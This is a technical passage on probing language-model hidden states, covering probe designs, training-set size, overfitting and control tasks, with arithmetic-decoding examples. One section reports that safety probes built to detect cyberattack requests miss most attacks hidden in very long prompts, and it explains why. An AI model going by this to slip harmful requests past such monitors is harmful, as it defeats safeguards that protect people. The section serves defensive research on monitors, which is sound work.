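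Štefánik and colleagues also decoded the earlier tokens of long numbers from the last token. In the 1B model, they recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. Llama splits a six-digit operand such as 842910 into two tokens, so the last one may well hold all six digits. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the model's output matrix, recovered at most about half of the preceding tokens, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that much of the number was missing.

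A built-in shape also makes very small datasets usable. When Štefánik and colleagues trained their probe on eleven months and tested it on the one left out, it predicted 11 of the 12 months correctly in every model. The older sine probe predicted between 5 and 10 correctly. The new probe always missed the first item in the list, even when they reversed the list, so this error comes from the probe.

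Waves may also explain why Dhanraj and Eliasmith's linear probe misread tens digits more than twice as often as ones or hundreds digits. A wave with a period of 100 changes smoothly, so it has almost the same value at 849 and 850, although their tens digits differ. One number in five lies next to such a boundary for the tens digit, one in 50 for the hundreds digit, and none for the ones digit. If this explanation is right, most of the misread tens digits should be in numbers ending in 9 or 0.

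### Multilayer probes

A multilayer probe puts a nonlinear step between two matrices:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $g$ acts on each number separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any reasonable function of the hidden state, including products like the colour of an Othello piece. A network with 512 hidden units needs about 2.1 million weights to read one digit from Llama 3.1 8B, about 50 times as many as a linear classifier.

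Training multilayer probes still takes little computation. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained 1,272 two-layer probes in about 50 minutes. The study concerns function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. To make one, Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state for prompts without examples from the average for prompts with correct examples. The tests covered 12 tasks on each of six models.

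In ten of those combinations, the function vector worked but the logit lens failed at every layer. Nadaf counted the lens as failing if the correct token was among its top ten predictions in at most 10% of cases. One of the ten was the task of giving a word's first letter, tested on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Both the logit lens and the tuned lens had a top-ten accuracy of 0.081, while a two-layer network reached 0.912 at layer 38 of 42. The same network trained on control labels, which pair the words with the wrong letters, reached 0.346.

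Nadaf concludes that the model encoded the letter nonlinearly. The comparison does not establish this, because the two-layer network was not only nonlinear but also trained on labelled examples of the task, unlike the lenses. The logit lens has to pick the letter from the whole vocabulary, while a trained probe soon learns that every answer is a letter. Ten of the 26 letters chosen at random would include the correct one 38% of the time. The study has no linear probe trained on the same labels, which would show whether decoding the letter requires a nonlinear probe. The test set is also small, at about 17 words (a fifth of 86).

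The stronger probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. The other five may contain no readable answer at the layers tested, or about 70 training words may be too few for the probe to find it. The tuned lens did much worse, closing one of the 14 such gaps counted in another part of the paper.

The network's success with capitals is puzzling. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it listed the correct capital among its top ten in 39.6% of cases at layer 2, its best layer. A capital normally belongs to one country, and the test countries did not occur in training, so training gave the network few examples of the correct answers. Some capitals share a first token, which would help a little. The rest of the result is unexplained, so for now it is doubtful that layer 2 is a good place to look for capitals.

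The networks scored between 0.82 and 0.88 at naming an object's colour on all six models, but they scored at least as high on control labels. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them.

### Pooling the layers instead of choosing one

The network in *Hyperdimensional Probe* avoids the choice of a single layer. It takes the last token's hidden states from the whole upper half of the stack. An algorithm called k-means sorts them into five clusters $C_1, \dots, C_5$ of similar vectors, and the researchers add up the cluster averages:

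$$\bar{h} = \sum_{c=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|C_c|} \sum_{l \in C_c} h_l$$

The compressed result is as long as one hidden state. States in neighbouring layers have a correlation of about 0.9, so the clusters tend to be runs of adjacent layers. Without this compression, the probe would be about ten times as large. The researchers say that simply adding all the layers gave a noisier result.

The formula is a weighted sum of layers that gives more weight to layers in small clusters. The norm of hidden states also grows with depth, so the last layers probably dominate. The method still depends on a choice of layers, though the clustering partly determines it, and the researcher can't tell from the result which layers held the content. The method would also leave out the early layers, where the transformer probe for arithmetic works best.

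A three-layer network with 55 to 71 million weights maps the pooled vector to a symbolic vector of 4,096 coordinates, each +1 or −1. Its training texts are analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", with the last word removed. The target vector is the sum of two pairs, each formed by binding a key, such as Denmark, to its value, such as krone. Including variations such as swapped keys and values, there were 395,944 training inputs.

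For the best language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and true vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. With shuffled inputs, the similarity was still about 0.5 because of how the target is built. The sum of two random ±1 coordinates is zero half of the time. If the rounding step turns zeros into −1, three quarters of all coordinates are −1, and a probe that always predicts −1 has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. A similarity of 0.89 means that the probe got about 94% of coordinates right, compared with 75% for always predicting −1.

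The researchers then tested the probe on sentences of the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Averaged over six language models, it found the missing word in 83% of cases. But these sentences reuse the pairs from the probe's training, and a probe of this size could detect "Mexico" in the hidden state and supply "peso" from that training. The same doubt applies to a result for Llama 4 Scout, where the probe found the answer and its key in 70% of the cases in which the answer was not among the model's top five tokens. The model may have encoded the answer without producing it, or the probe may have supplied it.

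### What a blank result means

On average over Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, the probe found nothing for 89.5% of mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", and 34.8% of analogies about categories. For the other kinds, the share was between 1% and 7%. The researchers interpret an empty result as a sign that the model's representation contains few concepts, and suggest that numerical analogies are rare in training data.

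A blank means the signal was very weak. The probe reports a concept if its cosine similarity is above 0.1. A perfect prediction would give about 0.5 after unbinding, while an unrelated concept would typically give about 0.016. The low blank rates for other analogies show that the probe generally works.

For numbers, though, a failure of the probe seems more likely. The blanks mean that the probe found neither 196 nor 98, even though 98 is in the prompt. Its target gives every number an unrelated random vector, so what it learns about 97 doesn't help it decode 98. Periodic probes succeed because their targets give related numbers related vectors. One of the two models is also OLMo 2 32B, whose numbers Kadlčík and colleagues' probe had trouble with too.

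The model's own answers help show whether a blank means the number is missing. If the model completes the analogy with 196, the last layer's state at the final token must contain enough information to produce that answer. That state is part of the pooled vector, so a blank in this case is a failure of the probe or the pooling. If blanks occurred only where the model answered wrongly, it would be more reasonable to think the numbers were absent. A periodic probe on the same states, one layer at a time, would then show whether they were missing or only hard for the original probe to read.

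### Attention probes

An attention probe reads all tokens but has to combine them by averaging. It uses one vector $q$ to decide how much each token counts and another vector $v$ to read the content:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^\top h_j}}{\sum_i e^{q^\top h_i}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, v^\top h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. If they are all equal, the probe is a linear probe on the average hidden state, and if the last token has all the weight, it is a linear probe on the last token. Researchers can add together several such averages, called heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$. Unlike a linear probe, an attention probe doesn't need the content to be at a known position. However, it can't multiply a value read from one token by a value read from another.

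In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of combining tokens in probes that detect conversations where a language model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on other datasets. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a high-stakes conversation scores higher than a low-stakes one.

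The attention probe did best on the development data, averaging above 0.95, but it was only slightly better than the plain average. On the test data, it did slightly worse than a "softmax" probe, which uses the same vector to score tokens and to weight them, so tokens with high scores count for more. The plain average was best when there were few training examples. The last-token probe did consistently badly.

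All these probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, a layer McKenzie and colleagues had chosen using an early probe design. This choice may have put the last-token probe at a disadvantage, because that probe can only use information from the conversation that has reached the last token by layer 31. A separate layer sweep for each probe would show how much of the last-token probe's poor result comes from the choice of layer.

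An attention probe takes very little computation to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the language model itself.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage over linear probes, but also a serious weakness. They built probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They measured error as a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 6.18% for a linear probe on the average hidden state and 3.53% for an attention probe that first passed each hidden state through a small multilayer network.

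Both probes were trained on short prompts. When the attack was hidden in a very long prompt, the linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks and the attention probe missed 87.9%. The softmax formula helps explain the attention probe's misses. Suppose 20 tokens carry the harmful request and their scores $q^\top h$ exceed those of the other tokens by $g$. For these 20 tokens to get half of the total weight, $g$ has to be about 3.9 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 10.7 in one of 900,000. A probe trained only on short prompts is unlikely to learn such a large gap.

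Training on long prompts as well reduced the error to 2.38% but made training 22 times as expensive. A cheaper alternative was to compute the attention average within windows of ten tokens and take the highest result. This probe, trained only on short prompts, had an error of 2.64% and missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Taking the maximum over single tokens missed only 0.4% of them but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

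Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This usually lowered the test error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. The probe's design mattered more, since with typical starting points the best design had an error 3.9 points below that of the linear probe on the average hidden state. A researcher with limited time is therefore better off trying other designs before more starting points.

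These tasks need one yes-or-no answer, so they don't test whether an attention probe can keep several values apart. For the arithmetic questions, each slot $s$ could have its own attention vector $q_s$ and its own small matrix $V_s$ with one row per possible value:

$$\hat{y}_s = \sum_j \alpha_{s,j}\, V_s h_j$$

An attention probe for all seven slots would have about 307,000 weights, a thirtieth of the transformer probe's 9.4 million. Attention would select the right number, and a linear map would decode its digit. Dhanraj's comparison lacks a linear probe on all tokens, and this would be a practical version of one. It could work only if a number's hidden state encodes whether the number is the first or second operand of the real question, so it should fail on the starting vectors and improve after the first layer or two. If it matched the transformer probe at layer 2, the digits would be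 linearly decodable at the numbers' own tokens, and the transformer probe's extra capacity would be unnecessary.

### Choosing a probe

The weights below are for reading one digit from hidden states of 4,096 numbers, unless the table says otherwise.

| Probe | Weights | Good choice when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on one token | 41,000 | The content has reached a known token | It misses products of features |
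| Circular | 8,200 | Values repeat in a cycle and examples are few | The model may not use a circle |
| Sine waves | 410,000 for all values from 0 to 999 | Some values never occur in training | The model may not use waves |
| Two-layer network | 2.1 million | The content is a product of features at one token | It can overfit or learn the task itself |
| Attention | 45,000 | The content's position varies | Long texts dilute short passages |
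| Small transformer | 9.4 million for all seven slots | The content depends on relations between tokens | It can do much of the computation itself |

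## How much training data a probe needs, and why deep layers overfit

Probes with more weights generally need more training examples, and probes on deep layers seem to need more than probes on shallow ones. In his thesis, Dhanraj plots the training and validation errors of his linear and transformer probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for smaller and larger training sets. Given these curves, one bad score is not enough to conclude that a deep layer has lost the content.

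### The curves in the thesis

With 1,000 examples, the linear probe's training RMSE falls steadily to about 0.014 at layer 17. The validation RMSE also falls at first, but rises after layer 17 and reaches 0.16 by layer 30. Always predicting the average target would give an RMSE of about 0.055, roughly a third of the probe's validation RMSE at layer 30.

Something in the training must have made the layer 30 probe give large, wrong outputs for unseen questions. Missing information can't explain an error of this size, because if the hidden state held nothing about the numbers, a well-trained probe would predict values near the average target.

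The gap between training and validation error probably opens before layer 17. A probe misreads a digit when it scores a wrong digit above the right one, which requires a squared error of at least 0.5. The linear probe at layer 17 misread 0.59 digits per number, or 1.18 per question, so its RMSE on unseen questions was at least $\sqrt{1.18 \times 0.5/2048} \approx 0.017$. If the errors were Gaussian and evenly spread, the RMSE would be closer to 0.04, about three times the training error. A gap of that size would look small on a plot that extends to 0.16.

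Dhanraj finds much less overfitting with 10,000 examples, and in one passage he writes that probes trained on this many do not overfit at all. But the larger set apparently had a single wording for each operation. The small set of 1,000 examples has eight operations and about five wordings of each, so it has only about 25 examples of each combination. He mentions the wording as a possible extra difficulty. Training on 1,000 examples with a single wording per operation would show how much of the overfitting comes from the sample size.

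The transformer probe's overfitting in deep layers also shrinks with more data. The plot's vertical axis ends at 0.055 for 1,000 examples and at 0.030 for 2,000. These axis limits suggest, but don't establish, that even the worst transformer probe did about as well as a constant guess, while the worst linear probe did three times as badly.

Dhanraj expects that a transformer probe with much more data could also decode the middle layers accurately. The data needs no manual labeling, since a program generates the questions. Storing one layer at a time would avoid most of the storage problem that kept his training set small. At 16 bits per number, the states of 20,000 prompts with 50 tokens each take about 8 gigabytes per layer.

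### When a linear probe can fit any labels

For each coordinate of the target, every training example adds one equation, which requires a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries to equal that coordinate's value. A thousand examples give 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknown weights. If the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any targets. In fact they have infinitely many, because 3,096 directions remain free.

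With 10,000 examples there are more equations than unknowns, so random targets almost never have an exact solution. Least squares still fits an average share $p/n$ of their variance, where $p$ is the number of weights per output and $n$ the number of examples. The table gives this share for $p = 4096$, along with the errors on real targets relative to the best possible linear probe. Both are calculated assuming Gaussian hidden states and an exact least-squares fit.

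| Examples | Random variance fitted | Training RMSE | RMSE on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | Depends on which exact fit training finds |
| 4,500 | 91% | 0.30 | 3.34 |
| 6,000 | 68% | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 0.98 | 1.02 |

A probe does especially badly when it has only slightly more training examples than weights. The examples then leave almost no freedom in choosing the weights, and the probe needs very large weights to fit nearly all the examples. With 4,500 examples, its error on unseen questions is more than three times the best possible.

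Classifiers can fit random labels even more easily, since each score only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. For 8,192 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all possible yes/no labellings. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence when a classifier has fewer than about 8,000 training examples.

The last two columns of the table also give a way to estimate how many directions a probe is really fitting. If the hidden states vary in only $q$ directions, then $q$ takes the place of $p$, and for $n$ well above $q$

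$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{unseen}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{training}}} \approx \frac{n}{n-q}$$

If the states varied in all 4,096 directions, the validation error with 10,000 examples would be 69% above the training error. Dhanraj's description suggests a much smaller gap. The states may vary in far fewer directions (a 10% gap, for example, would mean about 900), or training may have stopped well before it reached the least-squares fit.

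With 1,000 examples, an exact fit should exist, but the training error at layer 17 was still 0.014, so training stopped before reaching it. One likely reason is slow learning along directions with little variance, and the number format may be another. The files vdhanraj published for the main study store the linear probes' weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If the weights were also in this format during training, rounding would erase any update smaller than about 0.2% of a weight.

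### Ridge regression, principal components and early stopping

All the usual remedies keep the probe from relying on directions in which the training examples barely differ. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the first of which holds the content, while the second is irrelevant. There are two training examples:

- state $(1,\ 0.1)$ with target $1.2$
- state $(-1,\ 0.1)$ with target $-0.8$

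The first coordinate alone predicts both targets to within 0.2. A linear probe without a constant term can match them exactly with the weights $(1, 2)$, using the second coordinate to correct the remaining error of 0.2. For an unseen state $(1, -1)$ whose true target is 1, the exact fit predicts $1 - 2 = -1$.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights:

$$W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top X$$

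As before, $H$ holds the hidden states and $X$ the targets. A second remedy is to keep only the principal components with the most variance, which are the perpendicular directions along which the training states vary most. A third is to start gradient descent from zero and stop it early. In the example, each method gives the following result:

| Method | Weights | Prediction (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
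| Exact fit | 1, 2 | −1 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.95, 0.33 | 0.62 |
| One principal component | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 20 steps of gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 0.99, 0.08 | 0.91 |

The three methods have a similar effect because each multiplies the exact fit's weight along a principal component by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ for ridge regression and $1-(1-\eta s^2)^t$ for $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squares of the training states along that component. Dropping components sets the factor to 0 for the dropped components and leaves it at 1 for the rest. In the example, $s^2$ is 2 for the first coordinate and 0.02 for the second, so the second weight shrinks far more.

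This helps only if the content lies in directions with a lot of variance. If the first coordinate were the small one, the same methods would remove the content and keep the noise. The arithmetic target needs at most 61 of the 4,096 directions, and in a deep layer these could easily make up less than 5% of the variance. Keeping only the components that make up 95% of the variance might then discard the digits. Ridge regression is safer because it shrinks the weights on low-variance directions without removing them, and its penalty can be tuned on the validation set.

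Ridge regression is also quick to compute with few examples. The formula above inverts a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but the equivalent form $H^\top(HH^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}X$ inverts only a 1,000 × 1,000 one. A single decomposition of $HH^\top$ is enough to try every value of $\lambda$, so it is practical to tune the penalty separately at each layer. This tuning is necessary because the length of the hidden states changes from layer to layer.

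### Why the gap widens with depth

When a least-squares probe has more training examples than weights, stretching or rotating the space of hidden states changes its weights but not its predictions. With fewer examples than weights, many probes fit the data exactly. Which one training reaches depends on the geometry of the hidden states, because gradient descent started from zero approaches the fit with the smallest weights. Depth can therefore affect overfitting even if every layer holds the same content, since the geometry can differ between layers.

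The content may become weaker relative to everything else in the state. A direction with little variance needs large weights, so a fit with small weights will tend to combine thousands of irrelevant directions that happen to tell the 1,000 training questions apart. The probe then memorises the examples. But this has a limited effect on unseen questions. If the states varied equally in all 4,096 directions and contained nothing about the targets, the smallest exact fit would have an expected RMSE of

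$$0.055\sqrt{1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}} \approx 0.064$$

for $n = 1000$. Weak content can push the error slightly above that of a constant guess, but under these assumptions it can't produce 0.16.

A change in the number of directions could explain why deep layers overfit. If the states vary in $q$ directions instead of 4,096, the exact fit needs enormous weights when $q$ is close to the number of examples, just as it does with 4,500 examples in the table above. With 1,000 examples, the formulas for random targets give an RMSE of 0.16 at about 880 and 1,140 directions, and higher values in between. If questions vary along a few hundred directions in the early layers and about 1,000 at layer 30, the validation error would rise steeply with depth. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 directions would add only about 5% to the error.

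If this explanation is right, a probe trained on 500 examples at layer 30 should have an RMSE of about 0.07 or 0.08, which is lower than that of a probe trained on 1,000. This is an odd prediction, but it is easy to test. Real hidden states probably have no sharp cut-off between directions that vary and directions that don't, so the peak in error would be lower and wider than the formula suggests.

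Hidden states also get longer with depth, which affects a probe trained for a limited number of steps. Longer states increase $s^2$ in the factor $1-(1-\eta s^2)^t$, so the same training brings the probe closer to the exact fit. Length alone doesn't affect the predictions of the smallest exact fit, because doubling every state just halves the weights. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the probes in their 2025 study for 1,000 passes through the data. A training length that amounts to early stopping at layer 5 may be long enough to overfit at layer 30.

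Leftover starting weights are another possible cause, which the thesis doesn't discuss. A probe usually starts from small random weights. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights only along directions present in the training states. With 1,000 examples, at least 3,096 directions never receive an update, and the starting weights stay there for good. Let $W_0$ be the starting matrix and $P$ the projection onto the directions that the training states cover. For an unseen state $h$, the probe's output then contains the extra term

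$$W_0\,(I-P)\,h$$

This term is unrelated to the question's content, and it grows with the length of $h$. The published probes are standard PyTorch linear layers, whose default starting weights for 4,096 inputs are drawn uniformly between $-1/64$ and $1/64$. With those weights, the term would add an RMSE of about $\lVert(I-P)h\rVert/111$. To raise the error from 0.055 to 0.16, the part of the state outside the training directions, $(I-P)h$, would need a length of about 17. The training code may set other starting values, and optimisers such as Adam don't follow the rule exactly, so both need checking before relying on this estimate.

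Leftover weights would also explain why more data helps so much. If 10,000 training states cover all 4,096 directions, training can change the starting weights in every direction, at least slightly. The transformer probe's errors apparently never went far above those of the constant guess, which also fits this explanation, because transformer layers normally rescale their vectors and so stop a long hidden state from producing a long output.

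Four experiments would help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| The content is weaker | Measure the share of the states' variance that the labels explain at each layer | The gap grows where the share falls |
| The states vary in about 1,000 directions | Train on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples | The error peaks near 1,000 |
| Longer states speed up training | Rescale the states to the same average length at every layer | The gap narrows, even with starting weights of zero |
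| Starting weights remain | Start every weight at zero | The error at layer 30 falls sharply |

The probe should first be trained from zero weights on the original hidden states, because rescaling them would also shrink the leftover term. Leftover weights seem the more likely explanation for the value of 0.16. The alternative works only if the number of directions at layer 30 happens to be close to the size of Dhanraj's training set and the probe fits the training data almost exactly, which his probe had not done at layer 17. But both causes can act together, and neither explains why the validation error also rises somewhat after layer 17 in the larger study.

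### Predicting correct code from 444 tasks

Labels can take work to obtain. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used one example for each of 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems with automatic tests. The language model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The probe took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. About 40% of the attempts passed.

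Each split used 80% of the tasks for training, or about 355, few enough that a linear classifier could have matched any labels exactly. To limit the classifier, Di Cicco rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, kept the principal components that make up 95% of the variance, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because 355 examples can still have up to 354 principal components after centring, enough to fit almost any labelling.

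On held-out tasks, the probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 coordinates from the number of tokens in the prompt and subtracted the prediction. The probe still reached 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear relationships with length, but nonlinear models given only the length did no better than 0.657, so there is little reason to think a nonlinear relationship explains the rest.

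With so few examples, even a small leak between training and test data can noticeably raise a score. Each task appears only once, so no task can be in both sets. Di Cicco computed the scaling, the principal components and the length correction from the training tasks alone. He chose the layer and the penalty by nested cross-validation. He split each training set into five parts and validated on each part after training on the other four. He used the test tasks only after fixing both choices, and he repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits.

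The layer choice was unstable. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The average validation AUC differed by only 0.005 between the best and worst layers, so the result doesn't show that layer 30 is special. Di Cicco tested only layers 29 to 36, and since the best scores were at the shallow end of that range, an earlier layer could be better. In all 16 splits where layer 30 was chosen, the strongest available penalty was chosen too, so stronger ones would have been worth trying.

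The reported margin of ±0.008 understates the uncertainty for other programming tasks, because it describes the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives about ±0.035 for 178 passes and 266 failures. The lead over prompt length is much larger than that, so the main result holds.

Di Cicco also wanted to know whether successful repairs of failed code move the hidden state in a characteristic direction. Only 14 first repairs succeeded, and he drew no conclusion. A rough calculation supports this decision. If every coordinate varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the average of 14 successes and that of 252 failures would contain random noise of length

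$$\sqrt{2560\left(\tfrac{1}{14}+\tfrac{1}{252}\right)} \approx 14$$

Noise would mostly hide a real shift shorter than this. The correctness probe could work with 355 examples because it needed only one useful direction and had plenty of examples in both classes. Decoding all the digits and the operation of an arithmetic question takes 61 directions.

### Learning curves and description length

A probe's validation error at one training-set size reflects both how well that kind of probe could decode the content with unlimited data and how much error the shortage of data adds. A learning curve separates the two by plotting validation error for training sets of increasing size, with everything else unchanged.

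Well above the threshold, the squared error often follows a simple rule:

$$\text{RMSE}^2(n) \approx E^2 + \frac{c}{n}$$

$E$ is the error with unlimited data, and $c$ is larger for content that takes more examples to learn. Suppose a probe has an RMSE of 0.040 with 1,000 examples and 0.032 with 2,000. The rule gives $c = 1.15$ and $E = 0.021$, and it predicts that the error will come within 10% of $E$ at about 12,000 examples. Two points always fit this curve exactly, so checking it requires a third. For a linear probe on 4,096 inputs, points below about 10,000 examples are unreliable for fitting the curve.

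Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the whole learning curve into one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total cost is

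$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap. Nobody has to send anything in practice: the researcher trains the probe on growing subsets and adds up its average surprise on each next block.

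Here is an invented example for one digit in 1,000 questions, at two layers. The first 100 digits cost 332 bits at either layer.

| Probe trained on | Digits in the next block | Layer A, bits per digit | Layer B, bits per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The final probes are equally accurate, but sending the digits takes 552 bits in total using layer A and 1,372 using layer B, compared with 3,322 without a probe. The digit is therefore much easier to learn from layer A, a difference that shows up in the description length but not in the final accuracy.

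Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tags and a control task in which each word has a random tag. At the lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so ranking the tasks by accuracy put them in the wrong order. The description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which is the correct order because shorter is better. Across the ten probe designs they compared at this layer, the ranking by accuracy was wrong for eight, and the ranking by description length was correct for all ten.

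Description length also helped with choosing a layer. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The description lengths stayed well separated over five seeds, with layer 1's shorter. However, the training set had about 950,000 labelled words, far more than most studies of symbolic content can collect.

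The method looks less stable on smaller datasets. Voita and Titov also compute a second version, the variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. On their smallest dataset, with 6,851 labelled relations between words, this version gives layer 1 a slightly shorter code (8.0 kilobits against 8.4), while the block-by-block version gives layer 2 a slightly shorter one (8.6 against 8.8). They write that layer 2 is worse on every task, but this isn't true of the block-by-block figures for relations or named entities. When two layers are this close, neither accuracy nor description length can show which is better.

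Computing description length for the arithmetic probes requires converting their scores into probabilities. The ten scores for a digit can go through a softmax, with a scale fitted on part of the training data. Without that scale, an overfitted probe may be so confident in wrong digits that encoding the digits takes more bits with the probe than without it. The totals also depend on the sample size and the blocks, so only figures computed with the same blocks are comparable. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be one question out of 1,000, so starting with 5 or 10% makes more sense for a set that small.

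### A working procedure

1. Count the weights per output. If labels are free, generate about five times as many examples, or 20,000 for a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. If storage is the limit, save fewer layers instead of fewer prompts.
2. Set the test data aside and make sure that no question or task appears in more than one set. Compute every rescaling and projection from the training data alone.
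3. For a linear probe, solve the ridge regression directly or start gradient descent from zero. A network with hidden layers can't start with all its weights at zero, so use weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and stop when the validation error stops falling.
4. Choose the layer and the penalty together on validation data. If the best penalty is the strongest or weakest one tried, extend the range. With a few hundred examples, use nested cross-validation.
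5. Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data at every layer. Plot training and validation errors on the same axes, with a line for the constant guess.
6. If the validation error is above that line, fix the training before drawing any conclusion about the layer. If there is a wide gap that narrows with more data, collect more examples. If both errors are high and flat, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help, and a different probe or target might.
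7. Repeat the sweep with other training samples and starting weights. Report how much the best layer moves, along with the sample size and either the learning curve or the description length.

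## Checking that the probe reads the model and does not solve the task itself

A low error on unseen examples shows that a probe has learned something general, but the probe may have learned to solve the task itself instead of reading the answer from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if hidden states preserve the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A transformer probe on an early layer comes close to meeting these conditions, because it has the hidden state of every token, 9.4 million weights and its own attention.

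### What the layer 2 result shows

If the same small transformer were trained on the text of the arithmetic questions, without Llama, it would have to find the two numbers, work out the digits of each and recognise the operation from a word or two. A small network could learn this, and a short program could do it by pattern matching.

The low error at layer 2 therefore shows that the tokens are still easy to identify there, and that Llama's vectors for different numbers share digit features. It doesn't show that Llama has parsed the problem, such as by working out which number to divide by which. In all five of Dhanraj's wordings for square-modulo questions, the first operand comes before the second. If the other operations follow the same pattern, a probe can fill both slots correctly from the order of the numbers alone.

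For an engineer who only needs the operands, it doesn't matter whether Llama or the probe did the parsing, because the system computes the right answer either way. But the engineer should compare the probe with a program that takes the numbers straight from the prompt, which would make no digit errors on known wordings. The probe is useful only if the prompts vary too much for such a program or the content isn't written in the text at all.

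### The separability argument

Dhanraj makes the stronger claim that the linear probe's success shows Llama's hidden states already keep the two numbers and the operation apart. He argues that a linear map can only recombine information already in its input and "cannot create new separability where none exists".

The mathematics behind this is sound. Suppose that after the probe's matrix $W$ has acted on the hidden states, some vector $a$ separates two classes of question, with $a^\top(Wh) > c$ for one class and $a^\top(Wh) < c$ for the other. Since

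$$a^\top (W h) = (W^\top a)^\top h$$

the vector $W^\top a$ separates the same questions in the original hidden states. Nonlinear probes come with no such guarantee: one with a hidden layer can separate the colours of Othello pieces when linear probes can't. The argument therefore doesn't extend to the transformer probe at any layer.

Even for a linear probe, a low training error on few examples doesn't show that the probe reads the model. With only 1,000 examples, a linear probe can turn random noise into meaningful symbolic vectors for its training questions, though not for unseen ones. This contradicts Dhanraj's argument that no linear map could do so. The main study is much safer because it uses at least 10,000 examples, and noise can't explain its digit errors of about 1%.

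Dhanraj also suggests that language models trained on arithmetic naturally develop these separate representations. This is a claim about training, and separability can arise without any. In a transformer with random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens it may look at. Leave out the feed-forward networks and normalisation, and let $a$ and $b$ now be the starting vectors of the two numbers in a prompt of $n$ tokens with fixed wording. After two layers, the last token's state is

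$$h = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{n}\Big[(V_1 + V_2)(a + b) + V_2 V_1 (c_a a + c_b b)\Big]$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the random matrices that attention applies to the material it moves. For a number at position $i$, $c$ is the sum $\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$, which is larger for the number that comes first. The state therefore contains two different mixtures of $a$ and $b$. Each number has only 1,000 possible values and the state has 4,096 dimensions, so a matrix can generally separate the mixtures and solve for both numbers in the right order.

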